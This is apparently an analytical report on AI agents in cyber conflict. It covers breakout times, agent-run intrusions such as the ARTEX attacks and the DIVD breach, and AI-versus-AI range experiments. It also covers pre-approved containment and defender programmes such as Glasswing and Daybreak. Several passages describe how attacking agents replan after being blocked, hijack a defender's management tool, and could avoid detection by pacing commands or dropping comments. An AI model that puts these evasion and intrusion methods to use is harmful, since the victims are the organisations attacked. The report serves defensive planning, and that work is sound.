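At the 2018 average breakout time, a 71-minute response would have been in time for 55% of intrusions. At the 2025 average, it would be in time for only 9%. Cutting the response to 11 minutes raises the share to 68%, and cutting it to five raises it to 84%. Real breakout times won't follow this curve exactly, but it is more useful than treating 29 minutes as a deadline. Each minute saved stops a few more intruders, though no realistic response would stop the one who needs 27 seconds.

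Intruders usually take longer to steal data than to spread beyond the first machine. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 1.2 hours, down from 4.8, according to UnderDefense (2026). A team that responds in 71 minutes would therefore be in time to prevent the theft in about three-quarters of cases, but would usually be too late to confine the intruder to one machine.

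Criminal groups often specialise, so that one breaks in and another uses the access. Hand-over time is how long the first group takes to pass that access to the second. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, iXBT reports. That is too short to negotiate a sale, so the groups have presumably arranged the hand-over beforehand and automated it, which ordinary software can do without AI. Alder used to have most of a working day to deal with a minor infection on the print server before a more dangerous group arrived, but may now have only seconds.

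Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being discovered, so it measures T_detect. According to *Attack window compression*, the median in Mandiant's data fell from 24 days in 2020 to 11 days in 2024. Dwell time can fall because defenders detect intrusions faster, but also because extortionists finish sooner and announce themselves. Even 11 days is about 550 times the average breakout time. The two figures cover different sets of intrusions, but that can't explain such a large gap.

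### Timed attacks by agents

Few attacks by AI agents have published timings. iXBT reports that one of Amazon's decoy systems recorded an agent completing an attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The system logged 94 events, about one every eight seconds, with no syntax errors. Amazon wants attackers to get into its decoys, so the timing shows how fast an agent can work when nobody tries to stop it.

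Attack times against real victims vary more widely. In one campaign, attackers using ARTEX usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*. The PaperCut attacker took between 5 and 144 minutes to become domain administrator at the organisations where they succeeded. Unit 42 describes a ten-hour intrusion in which agents evaluated their results and replanned as they went.

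These times end at different points, so they can't be ranked. But they show that an attack run by agents can take hours, while some criminals break out in seconds with or without AI. Agents have a more consistent advantage in how many things they can try. CrowdStrike estimates that an agent can run about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person. In an attack on Argentine medical organisations, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it and had five password hashes from a domain controller 17 minutes later. A defender who blocks one route and leaves the others open may therefore gain little time.

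### Nineteen minutes and nineteen hours

On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a mostly volunteer organisation that looks for software flaws and warns the owners of affected systems. They used two zero-days in Zammad, a helpdesk program, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). Together, the flaws let them run commands on the server and take full control of it within seconds. DIVD could see that an AI agent was choosing its own next step after each action.

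iXBT reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another nine hours to contain the attack. The total is 28 hours and 19 minutes.

| Stage | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 minutes | 1% |
| First response | 19 hours | 67% |
| Containment | 9 hours | 32% |

Nineteen minutes would have been too slow for the fastest PaperCut intrusion but would have left 125 minutes to act against the slowest. DIVD's whole response took almost 12 times as long as that slowest intrusion. Halving DIVD's detection time would have saved less than ten minutes, while deciding on a response in one hour instead of 19 would have saved 18 hours.

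Some of the 19 hours presumably went to investigation rather than to deciding what to do, and investigation is hard when the attackers use previously unknown flaws. But a team can disconnect a helpdesk server before it knows which flaw let the attackers in, and investigate afterwards. Whether it does so depends mainly on who may give the order and whether they can be sure of the organisation's support if the alarm turns out to be false.

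DIVD says that its segmented network and its staff's actions after detection kept the attackers from going deeper. By then, the attackers had read and copied some data.

At other organisations, detection is the slow part. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hacken zonder vakkennis* describes the attack on the security company Barracuda, one of the ARTEX attacks. The attacker first used a forgotten access key on 1 November and within a day had moved from Barracuda's cloud accounts to its source code and servers. An employee noticed something odd on 4 November, after the attack had ended. No pre-approved response would have helped, because nobody knew about the intrusion while it was happening.

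An alert doesn't help either if nobody reads it. In a scenario from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the software detects an intrusion on a weekend but gives the alerts too low a priority to notify anyone on call. The same could easily happen at Alder if its antivirus program sends warnings to an inbox that the technician doesn't open until Monday.

### What gives agents away

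Current agents are often easy to spot. When ARTEX checked what a stolen Amazon cloud account could do, it produced 27 events in 23 seconds, @IT reports. On Microsoft's cloud, it wrote a test file and deleted it in about a third of a second. A person typing commands doesn't leave a log like that. Another ARTEX intrusion left 240 log events, including errors that suggest several agents had overwritten one another's work.

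DIVD called the attack in its case "loud and very very messy". The agent tried to intercept network traffic but spoiled the attempt by guessing passwords at the same time. The long explanations in its code comments also made the investigators' work easier.

A team can detect an intrusion and still fail to stop it in time. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the FBI warns that ARTEX's heavy traffic can set off alarms, but the attacks are often too fast for human defenders. Google also distinguishes between detecting an attack and stopping it.

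Google also expects the telltale traces to fade as agents and their operators improve. An operator can already remove some of them easily by telling the agent to leave out the comments or wait between commands. But if the agent on Amazon's decoy had limited itself to one event a minute, its attack would have taken about an hour and a half instead of 13 minutes, giving a security team much more time to respond. A better agent could partly avoid this delay by needing fewer attempts, although Irregular's few evasion tests show little progress so far.

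Investigators can only describe the agents they caught, so the evidence probably overstates how noisy agents are. Speed is an imperfect sign of an agent, because backup programs and administrators' scripts also work in bursts. The SANS scenario begins with three days of automated probing that blends into the victim's own automation.

Signs of what an intruder is doing should stay useful for detection longer than signs of how the intruder works. ARTEX listed more than 110,000 objects in one victim's directory of accounts and machines, and elsewhere it created administrator accounts. An intruder who wants control of a network has to do some of this, however fast the intrusion moves. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers using the tool to speed up their existing work, such as mapping networks and attacking passwords. If that is right, defenders can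 keep many of their existing detection rules, as long as something acts on the alerts quickly enough.

### Agents against active defenders

Most cyber ranges, including Zero Energy, can't test this because they have no response team. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments in which one AI agent attacked a simulated network while another defended it. Half used a company network and half used a military one.

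The defending agent used either Opus 4.6 or a smaller specialised model. It started 30 minutes before the attacker, which gave it time to change passwords and tighten firewall rules. It then watched the alerts and could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. The attacking agent used Opus 4.6 and imitated one of five known state-linked groups. It received an entry point and a set of objectives, and it won if it gained control of the domain or took over at least three machines. Each experiment lasted about six hours.

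| Network | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | The attacker won all ten and took over 2 to 12 machines each time |
| Military | 10 | The defender held the network or the two sides reached a stalemate |

The winner depended on the network, not on the defending model or the group that the attacker imitated. In the team's earlier work on dynamic cyber ranges, an unopposed agent needed about four hours to take over a company network and about 48 hours in total for a military one, so an attacker with five and a half hours might have failed on the military network even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that longer sessions would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. Even so, the military result is much better evidence for the value of a well-divided network than for the value of AI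 defenders.

The company results suggest that fast decisions may not be enough. These defenders could act without waiting for permission and still lost every time, usually within two to three hours. The earlier study was slightly more encouraging, since adding AI defenders reduced the attackers' success by 0 to 55%, depending on the experiment.

In eight of the ten company experiments, the attacker also took over Velociraptor, the program the defender used to manage its machines, and sent its own commands through it. A program that can isolate every computer in a company can usually control them too, so Alder should protect it at least as carefully as its domain administrator account.

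The 20 experiments used only two networks, so as evidence they are closer to two independent examples than to 20. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies the specialised defending model, and the attacking model is several generations behind GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published a comparable test of the newest models against a human security team.

### Containment approved in advance

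If deciding how to contain an attack would take longer than the attack itself, the organisation has to decide beforehand. In pre-approved containment, it chooses which alarms justify which actions, and software carries out those actions without further approval.

*To be xor not to be*, from the security company Darktrace, describes malware that took over a device on a customer's network. Darktrace's product could have blocked all of the device's outgoing connections for an hour, but the customer had set it to wait for human confirmation, so it did nothing. The device made hundreds of thousands of connections to the attackers before somebody removed it. Darktrace claims that an automatic block would have prevented the attack entirely. The company sells the product and can't prove this, but the block is well chosen because it affects only one device, ends by itself, and gives a person an hour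 to investigate.

Whether to automate an action depends on its cost and on how reliable the alarm is. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that Alder avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of the disruption. Acting at once is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

Suppose isolating an office laptop for an hour costs £100 and prevents £20,000 of damage if the intrusion is real. Isolation is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 200 is real. Stopping the factory might cost £100,000 and prevent £200,000 of damage, so Alder would want more than half of such alarms to be real.

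Even one real intrusion per 200 alarms can be a hard standard to meet. If the software raised 50 alarms a day, meeting it would require a real intrusion every four days. Alder surely has far fewer, so most of the alarms would be false, and isolating laptops would cost it £5,000 a day. The technician would soon switch the system off. Alder needs to reduce false alarms first, for example by acting only when a machine does two suspicious things at once.

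An attacker could also exploit automatic containment. If several wrong passwords lock an account, an intruder can lock out the whole office by deliberately entering wrong passwords for every account. Requiring human approval before the software isolates more than a set number of accounts or machines would reduce that risk.

| Action at Alder Joinery | If the alarm is false | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
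| Block one laptop's outgoing connections for an hour | One employee loses an hour | Software |
| Disconnect the print server | Nobody can print | Software |
| Suspend an administrator's account | The technician may be unable to respond | Software, if a protected spare account exists |
| Cut the link between office and factory | New orders don't reach the saws | Software at night, a person during the day |
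| Stop the saws | Alder loses production, and a sudden stop may be unsafe | A person |
| Erase and rebuild a server | Alder may lose data and evidence | A person |

Suchit Karnik of the technology company RAH Infotech told Business Standard that he expects most companies to adopt "bounded autonomy", in which AI investigates alerts and handles routine actions while people make the critical decisions. Eurasia Review similarly argues that defensive AI should not be allowed to shut down a plant indiscriminately, and that accountable operators should make the decisions with more serious consequences. This is sensible if an operator is available. But if nobody answers the phone at three in the morning, a rule requiring human approval means that nothing gets done. Alder could settle that in advance too by letting the software cut the link to the factory if the technician hasn't replied within ten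 minutes.

How easily a defender can contain an intruder also depends on how the organisation has set up its accounts. iXBT cites a survey of 89 organisations that use or test AI agents. Those that gave each agent a separate identity were almost twice as likely to say they could revoke an agent's access within minutes. If several programs share one key, revoking it stops all of them, so whoever has to decide will hesitate. Alder can avoid this problem by giving each program its own key before an attack.

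## Do AI agents help defenders as much as attackers?

The skills that let an agent break into a network also let it find that network's weaknesses for the owner. Alder Joinery's technician could ask an agent to look for shared keys, forgotten services and weak settings before an intruder does. But Alder is no safer until somebody fixes what the agent finds, and an intruder can use a weakness immediately.

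### What defensive agents do

Software makers use agents mainly to find and repair flaws in code. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes how Codex Security, the company's product for this work, examines a program. The agent starts with a threat model of what an attacker might want and where they could get in. It then looks for plausible flaws, checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, gathers evidence, writes a fix and tests it. People choose which findings to pursue and which changes to accept.

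Agents report many flaws that aren't real or don't matter, so a person or a tool has to check each one. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams in a British pilot did this. One team ran six agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. Another team gave a model results from ordinary scanners as leads, then had more agents work out whether separate weaknesses combined into a route of attack.

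Other agents watch running networks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional monitoring compares events with fixed rules, whereas an agent can remember earlier events, look up related accounts and machines, and fetch more logs when something seems odd. If Alder's print server contacted an unfamiliar address, an agent could check which account was active and whether other machines had done the same, then give the technician a short explanation instead of just an alarm. Security companies already sell versions of this. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, CrowdStrike uses OpenAI's models to assess cloud risks, and Darktrace uses them to add business context to incidents. These are product descriptions without measured results, so the evidence that agents are good investigators is much weaker than the evidence that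 they find flaws.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

Many weaknesses are misconfigurations, which are settings that give somebody more access than the owner intended. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for them in a copy of its own research platform. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine.

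Of the three methods AISI tried, a coding agent that only read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some described AISI's deliberate design choices. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most human time overall.

In the second method, an agent probed the live copy on its own. In the third, a security researcher steered a model and approved each action. Both methods found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

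When an agent has to carry out the attack, its success proves that the attack works, which probably explains why these methods gave clearer results. The attack also tests the defender's alerting system. One basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to use other credentials. An agent that investigates alerts would not have helped with the basic system, because it would have had no alerts to investigate.

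### The British government pilots

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's pilot covered public code from nine government organisations. In a month, the teams produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. One flaw would have let an outsider post a specially written comment to run commands on a server that automatically built and tested software for a government service. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some of the findings were already known, and other protections covered them.

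ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities by October. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) gives a later total of 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. In CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*, a government spokesperson made the narrower claim that all the critical weaknesses had been fixed, so it is unclear how many of the others still need work.

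The token cost excludes staff time. If an engineer who costs £400 a day spends half a day checking and fixing each finding, the labour costs £200 per finding. That is about six times the token cost, so a cheaper model would hardly change the total.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month or so. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Two months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 found in two weeks with the older Opus 4.6.

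Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The figures for that search are public, so readers can see how many findings led to a fix. The May figures for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
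| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, the models found about 91 possible flaws a day, Anthropic reported 21, and maintainers patched three. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 reports that had no known patch would take nearly four years, even if no more arrived. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some reports will turn out to be duplicates and Anthropic may not notice every fix. But the gap is too large for duplicates and missed fixes to explain all of it.

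Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and judged 94.2% of them real. That share includes flaws others had already reported and flaws the maintainer will probably never fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

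Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Results from one program can't disprove an average over hundreds, but they show that a maintainer may do a lot of work for little benefit.

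The models also overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he used Anthropic's public record.

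His count of fixes is also lower than Anthropic's. In November, 217 findings were marked as fixed in that record, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Since September, the record had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. The reason for the difference isn't public. After the May results, Schneier had already complained about the missing details in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic withholds them so that attackers can't use unfixed flaws, and it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check the details later. This precaution is reasonable, but for now outsiders can't determine which count is right.

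Organisations fix their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Claude Security tool, using Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the faster patching largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through a volunteer and a formal disclosure process.

### OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders

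OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the system-level blocks that can interfere with ordinary defensive work. Daybreak Red provides models trained for advanced work such as building exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

The access levels differ greatly in what the models will do. On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. A defender who needs a working exploit as proof gets little from Blue. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. Since September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

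OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to search one popular operating system kernel and found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges. It also reported in June that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged another 500,000 or more to be fixed. The human-reviewed count is safer to rely on, since a finding can disappear from an automated scan because somebody deleted the code or it was never a real flaw.

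For open-source projects, OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings and proposed fixes before they reach the maintainers. An initial five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. That is small compared with Codex Security's totals, but paying researchers to do this work addresses the reviewer shortage that has held back Glasswing.

### Why defence could gain more in the long run

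A system's owner can read the source code, see the settings and test an attack on a copy where failure does no harm. A software maker can also search for flaws before it releases a program, when attackers have no copy to examine. Once the maker fixes a flaw, the update protects every customer that installs it. A single change to the print software can therefore protect Alder and its competitors, whereas an attacker has to break into each company separately.

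Zero-days may also lose their value sooner. According to RAND research cited in Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, exploits for unknown flaws have historically stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after being found privately. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a common remote-access program, has now seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already found. If this becomes normal, an attacker who hoards a flaw risks losing it when a defender finds it too. But attackers will also find flaws that defenders have reported and not yet fixed, so a backlog of repairs becomes more dangerous.

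The benefit to defenders depends heavily on how thoroughly they search. Suppose a program has k exploitable flaws left and an attacker has a probability q of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Flaws left | Attacker finds each with 10% probability | Attacker finds each with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 100% |
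| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

Fixing 50 of 100 flaws barely helps, because an attacker needs only one. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few. Defenders therefore benefit in the long run only if software makers fix flaws faster than new code adds them, until few are left.

Most software doesn't seem close to running out of flaws. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025. The count would suggest that Microsoft was running out only if it started falling while the search effort didn't. Curl may be further along, since a capable model found little of importance in the reports that Stenberg analysed.

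Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software far more secure, and hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". It also warns of new risks in the meantime, while people find flaws quickly but are slow to patch them.

### Why attackers could gain more during the transition

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents help attackers more than defenders. They start from an idea they credit to Slayton, that a shortage of skilled people has shaped the economics of both attack and defence. Expert attackers were expensive, so they concentrated on valuable targets or widely used software. Agents make it affordable to attack obscure software and small organisations as well. They also cite earlier papers by Potter et al. and Carlini et al., who expect AI to benefit attackers more.

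Much of their argument rests on the low cost of failure. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability s and brings in G when it works, it is worth making when:

s × G > c

Suppose a successful break-in is worth £1,000. An attacker who pays an expert £500 per attempt profits only if more than half the attempts succeed, while one who pays £1 per attempt to run an agent profits if more than one in a thousand do. An agent that invents details or gives up halfway can therefore still be profitable if it has enough targets.

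Mistakes by AI agents harm defenders more than attackers. If an attacker's agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the exploit fails and the attacker has wasted a few tokens. A false report to a maintainer wastes the time of someone who could have fixed a real flaw. A fix that breaks the program is worse, so maintainers have to test fixes before releasing them. Customers then have to install them, which usually happens weeks later. Meanwhile, attackers can use every published fix as a starting point in their search for flaws, and a single month can bring 1,100 fixes.

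The argument is strongest for attacks by criminals who don't care which company they rob, and weaker for attacks on a particular company that notices failed attempts. Zhuo and colleagues mostly examine the safeguards that AI developers build into models, and deliberately leave aside other defences such as monitoring and network segmentation. They are probably right that safeguards won't stop an attacker who controls an open-weight model, but that doesn't show attackers will gain more overall.

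They don't think defence is hopeless either. They want defenders to build attacking agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend. AISI took a similar approach when it searched its own cloud, using an attacking agent to prove the five-step route.

Exploitation did not surge in early 2026. The Next Web, using VulnCheck's data from July, reports that published vulnerabilities increased by 45% compared with the previous six months, while those known to be exploited increased by 10%. Attackers were confirmed to have exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI (1.3%), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. This is decent evidence that finding many more vulnerabilities doesn't automatically lead to many more attacks. But the data end before the PaperCut campaign and the spread of ARTEX, and the number of victims per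 flaw can rise even when the number of exploited flaws is stable.

The arguments that AI agents favour defenders and that they favour attackers mostly apply to different periods and different software. Defenders should gain more where a software maker keeps searching for flaws and customers install updates promptly. Attackers probably gain more against slow organisations until those organisations install the updates, and they may keep that advantage permanently against equipment that nobody maintains.

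### Delays that a better model doesn't shorten

Longer task horizons help defenders examine large programs and find flaws that only matter in combination. SpecterOps, the security company that helped AISI build Zero Energy, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had solved problems in less than a day that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. Attackers benefit from the same persistence when they study a fix to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs, or when they move through a network. But an attacker may be able to give an agent nearly the whole job, which a defender usually can't do.

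Suppose that finding a flaw takes 20 days, writing a fix takes 14, and installing it on customers' machines takes 43, for a total of 77 days. If agents cut the first two stages by 90%, the total drops to about 46 days. A much better model that cuts them by another 90% saves only three more days, because nearly all the remaining time is installation. An attacker doesn't need anyone's permission to use an exploit, so if building one takes ten days, the same two improvements would cut the attacker's total time to one day and then to about two and a half hours.

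Changes in how people work can save defenders more time than a better model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a central service that monitors government systems for vulnerabilities had helped cut the time to fix them from 50 days to eight. He did not credit AI agents with this. The OpenSSH team has also decided to change its procedure, by releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up.

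Some delays protect users, so removing them adds risk. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). That could be sensible for an exposed server but reckless for a factory controller. Researchers also traditionally wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. This delay now protects users less than it did, because attackers who can work out the flaw from the patch don't have to wait for the details.

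### Who can use these tools

| Organisation | What agents can do for it | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Large software maker | Search and repair its own code, often with restricted models | Testing fixes and getting customers to install them |
| Government department or bank | Check its code, settings and alerts | Old systems and slow approvals |
| Volunteer software project | Find flaws and draft fixes | Too few people to review them |
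| Small firm such as Alder | Check its settings and explain alerts | No access to suppliers' code, and one technician |
| Owner of unsupported equipment | Find out which machines are at risk | Nobody writes the fix |

Access to the strongest models has widened but still requires approval. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Glasswing grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI had extended verified access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which helps more with the cost of tokens than of staff.

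Governments can also interrupt access. NDTV Profit's *US Government Turns To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity Audits* reports that earlier in 2026 the White House demanded that Anthropic ban foreign nationals from using Fable, the safeguarded public version of Mythos, which led to a temporary worldwide suspension. A British or French security team that depends on one American model should therefore have a second model ready.

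Volunteer projects have the widest gap between the flaws they find and those they can fix. OpenAI cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard finding that, in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology sector, warns that when companies pool findings and fixes privately, those that can pay get the fixes first, even though everyone uses the software.

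Alder doesn't need the strongest model to benefit. AISI got useful results from every model it tried, and in the government pilot, how teams used a model mattered more than which one they chose. The technician could ask a publicly available agent to review the firewall rules and list everything exposed to the internet, which would probably include the print server. The agent couldn't fix the print software because Alder doesn't have the source code, but the technician could take the server off the internet.

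## How should planners set dates when capability doubles within months?

Alder Joinery's technician can take the print server off the internet before lunch. Replacing the factory's control system is much slower, because the firm has to find the money, choose a supplier, test the new equipment alongside the old and stop production to make the switch. That could easily take two years, and attackers' agents will improve during that time.

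### Two years of doubling

If a programme takes L months and the time horizon of the best models doubles every T months, the horizon at completion is this many times today's:

2^(L/T)

| Length of programme | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
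| 24 months | 4 times | 8 times | 34 times |
| 36 months | 8 times | 23 times | 202 times |

The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months are AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026, and the 12-month figure allows for a considerable slowdown. The choice between AISI's two estimates makes little difference for a six-month job, but over a three-year programme the faster one gives a multiple nine times as large. Delays also raise the multiple. If Alder's two-year project finishes six months late, it rises from 34 to 83 at the faster rate.

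Some national programmes take even longer, such as Cyber Shield, a British automated defence system that will take five years, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade body for technology companies. Over 60 months, the formula gives a growth factor of 181 at the slower rate and nearly 7,000 at the faster one, a range too wide for anyone to write a useful specification.

A programme divided into stages depends less on the forecast. If Alder reviews its security requirements every three months, the horizon grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 between reviews. The total growth over two years is the same, but Alder doesn't have to guess it at the start.

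### Why the multiple is not a forecast

The formula assumes that growth continues at a constant rate, which AISI does not claim. It also needs a starting value, and nobody has had one since the best models became too capable for AISI's timed tasks to measure.

A longer horizon also doesn't mean proportionally more damage. Suppose that stealing Alder's designs would take an expert 16 hours, and that the attacker's model has a 50% horizon of four hours. With the slope used earlier (a = 0.7), its chance of success is about 20%. An eightfold increase in the horizon raises the chance to 67%, and a 34-fold increase raises it to 90%. The larger increase gives a horizon more than four times as long as the smaller one does, but makes success only about a third more likely. Once the horizon is much longer than the job, further doublings make little difference to Alder, although they could matter a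 lot to a bank with much stronger defences.

Damage can also increase without any improvement in the best models if more people start using them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The time horizon cannot have grown that much in a month. It is likelier that tools such as ARTEX spread and that victims became quicker to suspect AI.

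### How earlier expectations fared

| Expectation | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: AI will almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, already down to days | Researchers built working PaperCut attacks within a day |
| NCSC, May 2025: in the near term, only highly capable states will get AI's full potential in advanced operations | Doubtful, since an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits |
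| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | No documented case against a live defence |
| AISI, November 2025: the horizon doubles every 8 months | AISI's estimate was 4.7 months by February, and the models of April exceeded both trends |
| AISI: no model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it |
| Koch, 2026: criminal services will package agents' work in 18 to 36 months | Attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026 |

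The NCSC was mostly right about the direction of change, and its warning that "technical surprise is likely" has held up. Its prediction about automated attacks is easy to misread because "unlikely", on the probability scale that British government analysts use, means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. An organisation that took the prediction as a promise of safety until 2027 ignored a risk of about three in ten.

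AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reports. Because Astra came out in September, AISI was wrong by at least four months, which is most of a doubling period at its February rate.

Koch's 18-month forecast also looks too late. Even counted from January 2026, it runs to July 2027, about a year after attackers began using ARTEX. The comparison is slightly unfair because ARTEX was a free program for legitimate testing, while Koch was describing a criminal service industry. Still, a packaged tool that could run a multi-step campaign arrived well ahead of his schedule.

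Some developments have been slower than people feared. In the first half of 2026, known exploitation grew much less than the number of published flaws. A few forecasts from one unusual year also can't establish a general rule, and people tend to remember the surprising ones. But the forecasts that were wrong about what models and tools can do all underestimated progress, so it is prudent to treat an official date as the latest sensible deadline and aim to finish earlier where that takes little extra money or effort.

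### Planning to a date

A date helps with budgets and contracts, and it can show that a programme is already late. In June 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI against known flaws in the old technology of Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*. A hospital that needs two years to replace unsupported equipment had to start in January 2026 to finish before 2028. If it has not started, it needs temporary protection whatever it decides about the replacement.

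The weakness of this approach is that the date can move by more than a year. AISI's two doubling times give dates 16 months apart for reaching an eight-hour horizon. If the earlier date proved right, a planner who had relied on the later one would have no protection in between.

### Planning to a trigger

A planner can also decide in advance what to do when a particular event occurs. This avoids having to predict the event, but it works only if the response takes less time than the warning gives. If R is the response time and W is the time from the event until ordinary attackers have the capability, the condition is:

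R < W

GPT-6 Astra shows how much W depends on the choice of event. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match Astra between January and April 2027.

| Event | Date | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says that it cannot rule out its Critical level for Astra | 7 August 2026 | About five to eight months |
| AISI reports that Astra has solved Zero Energy | 1 December 2026 | About one to four months |
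| An open-weight model matches Astra | Not yet | Almost none |

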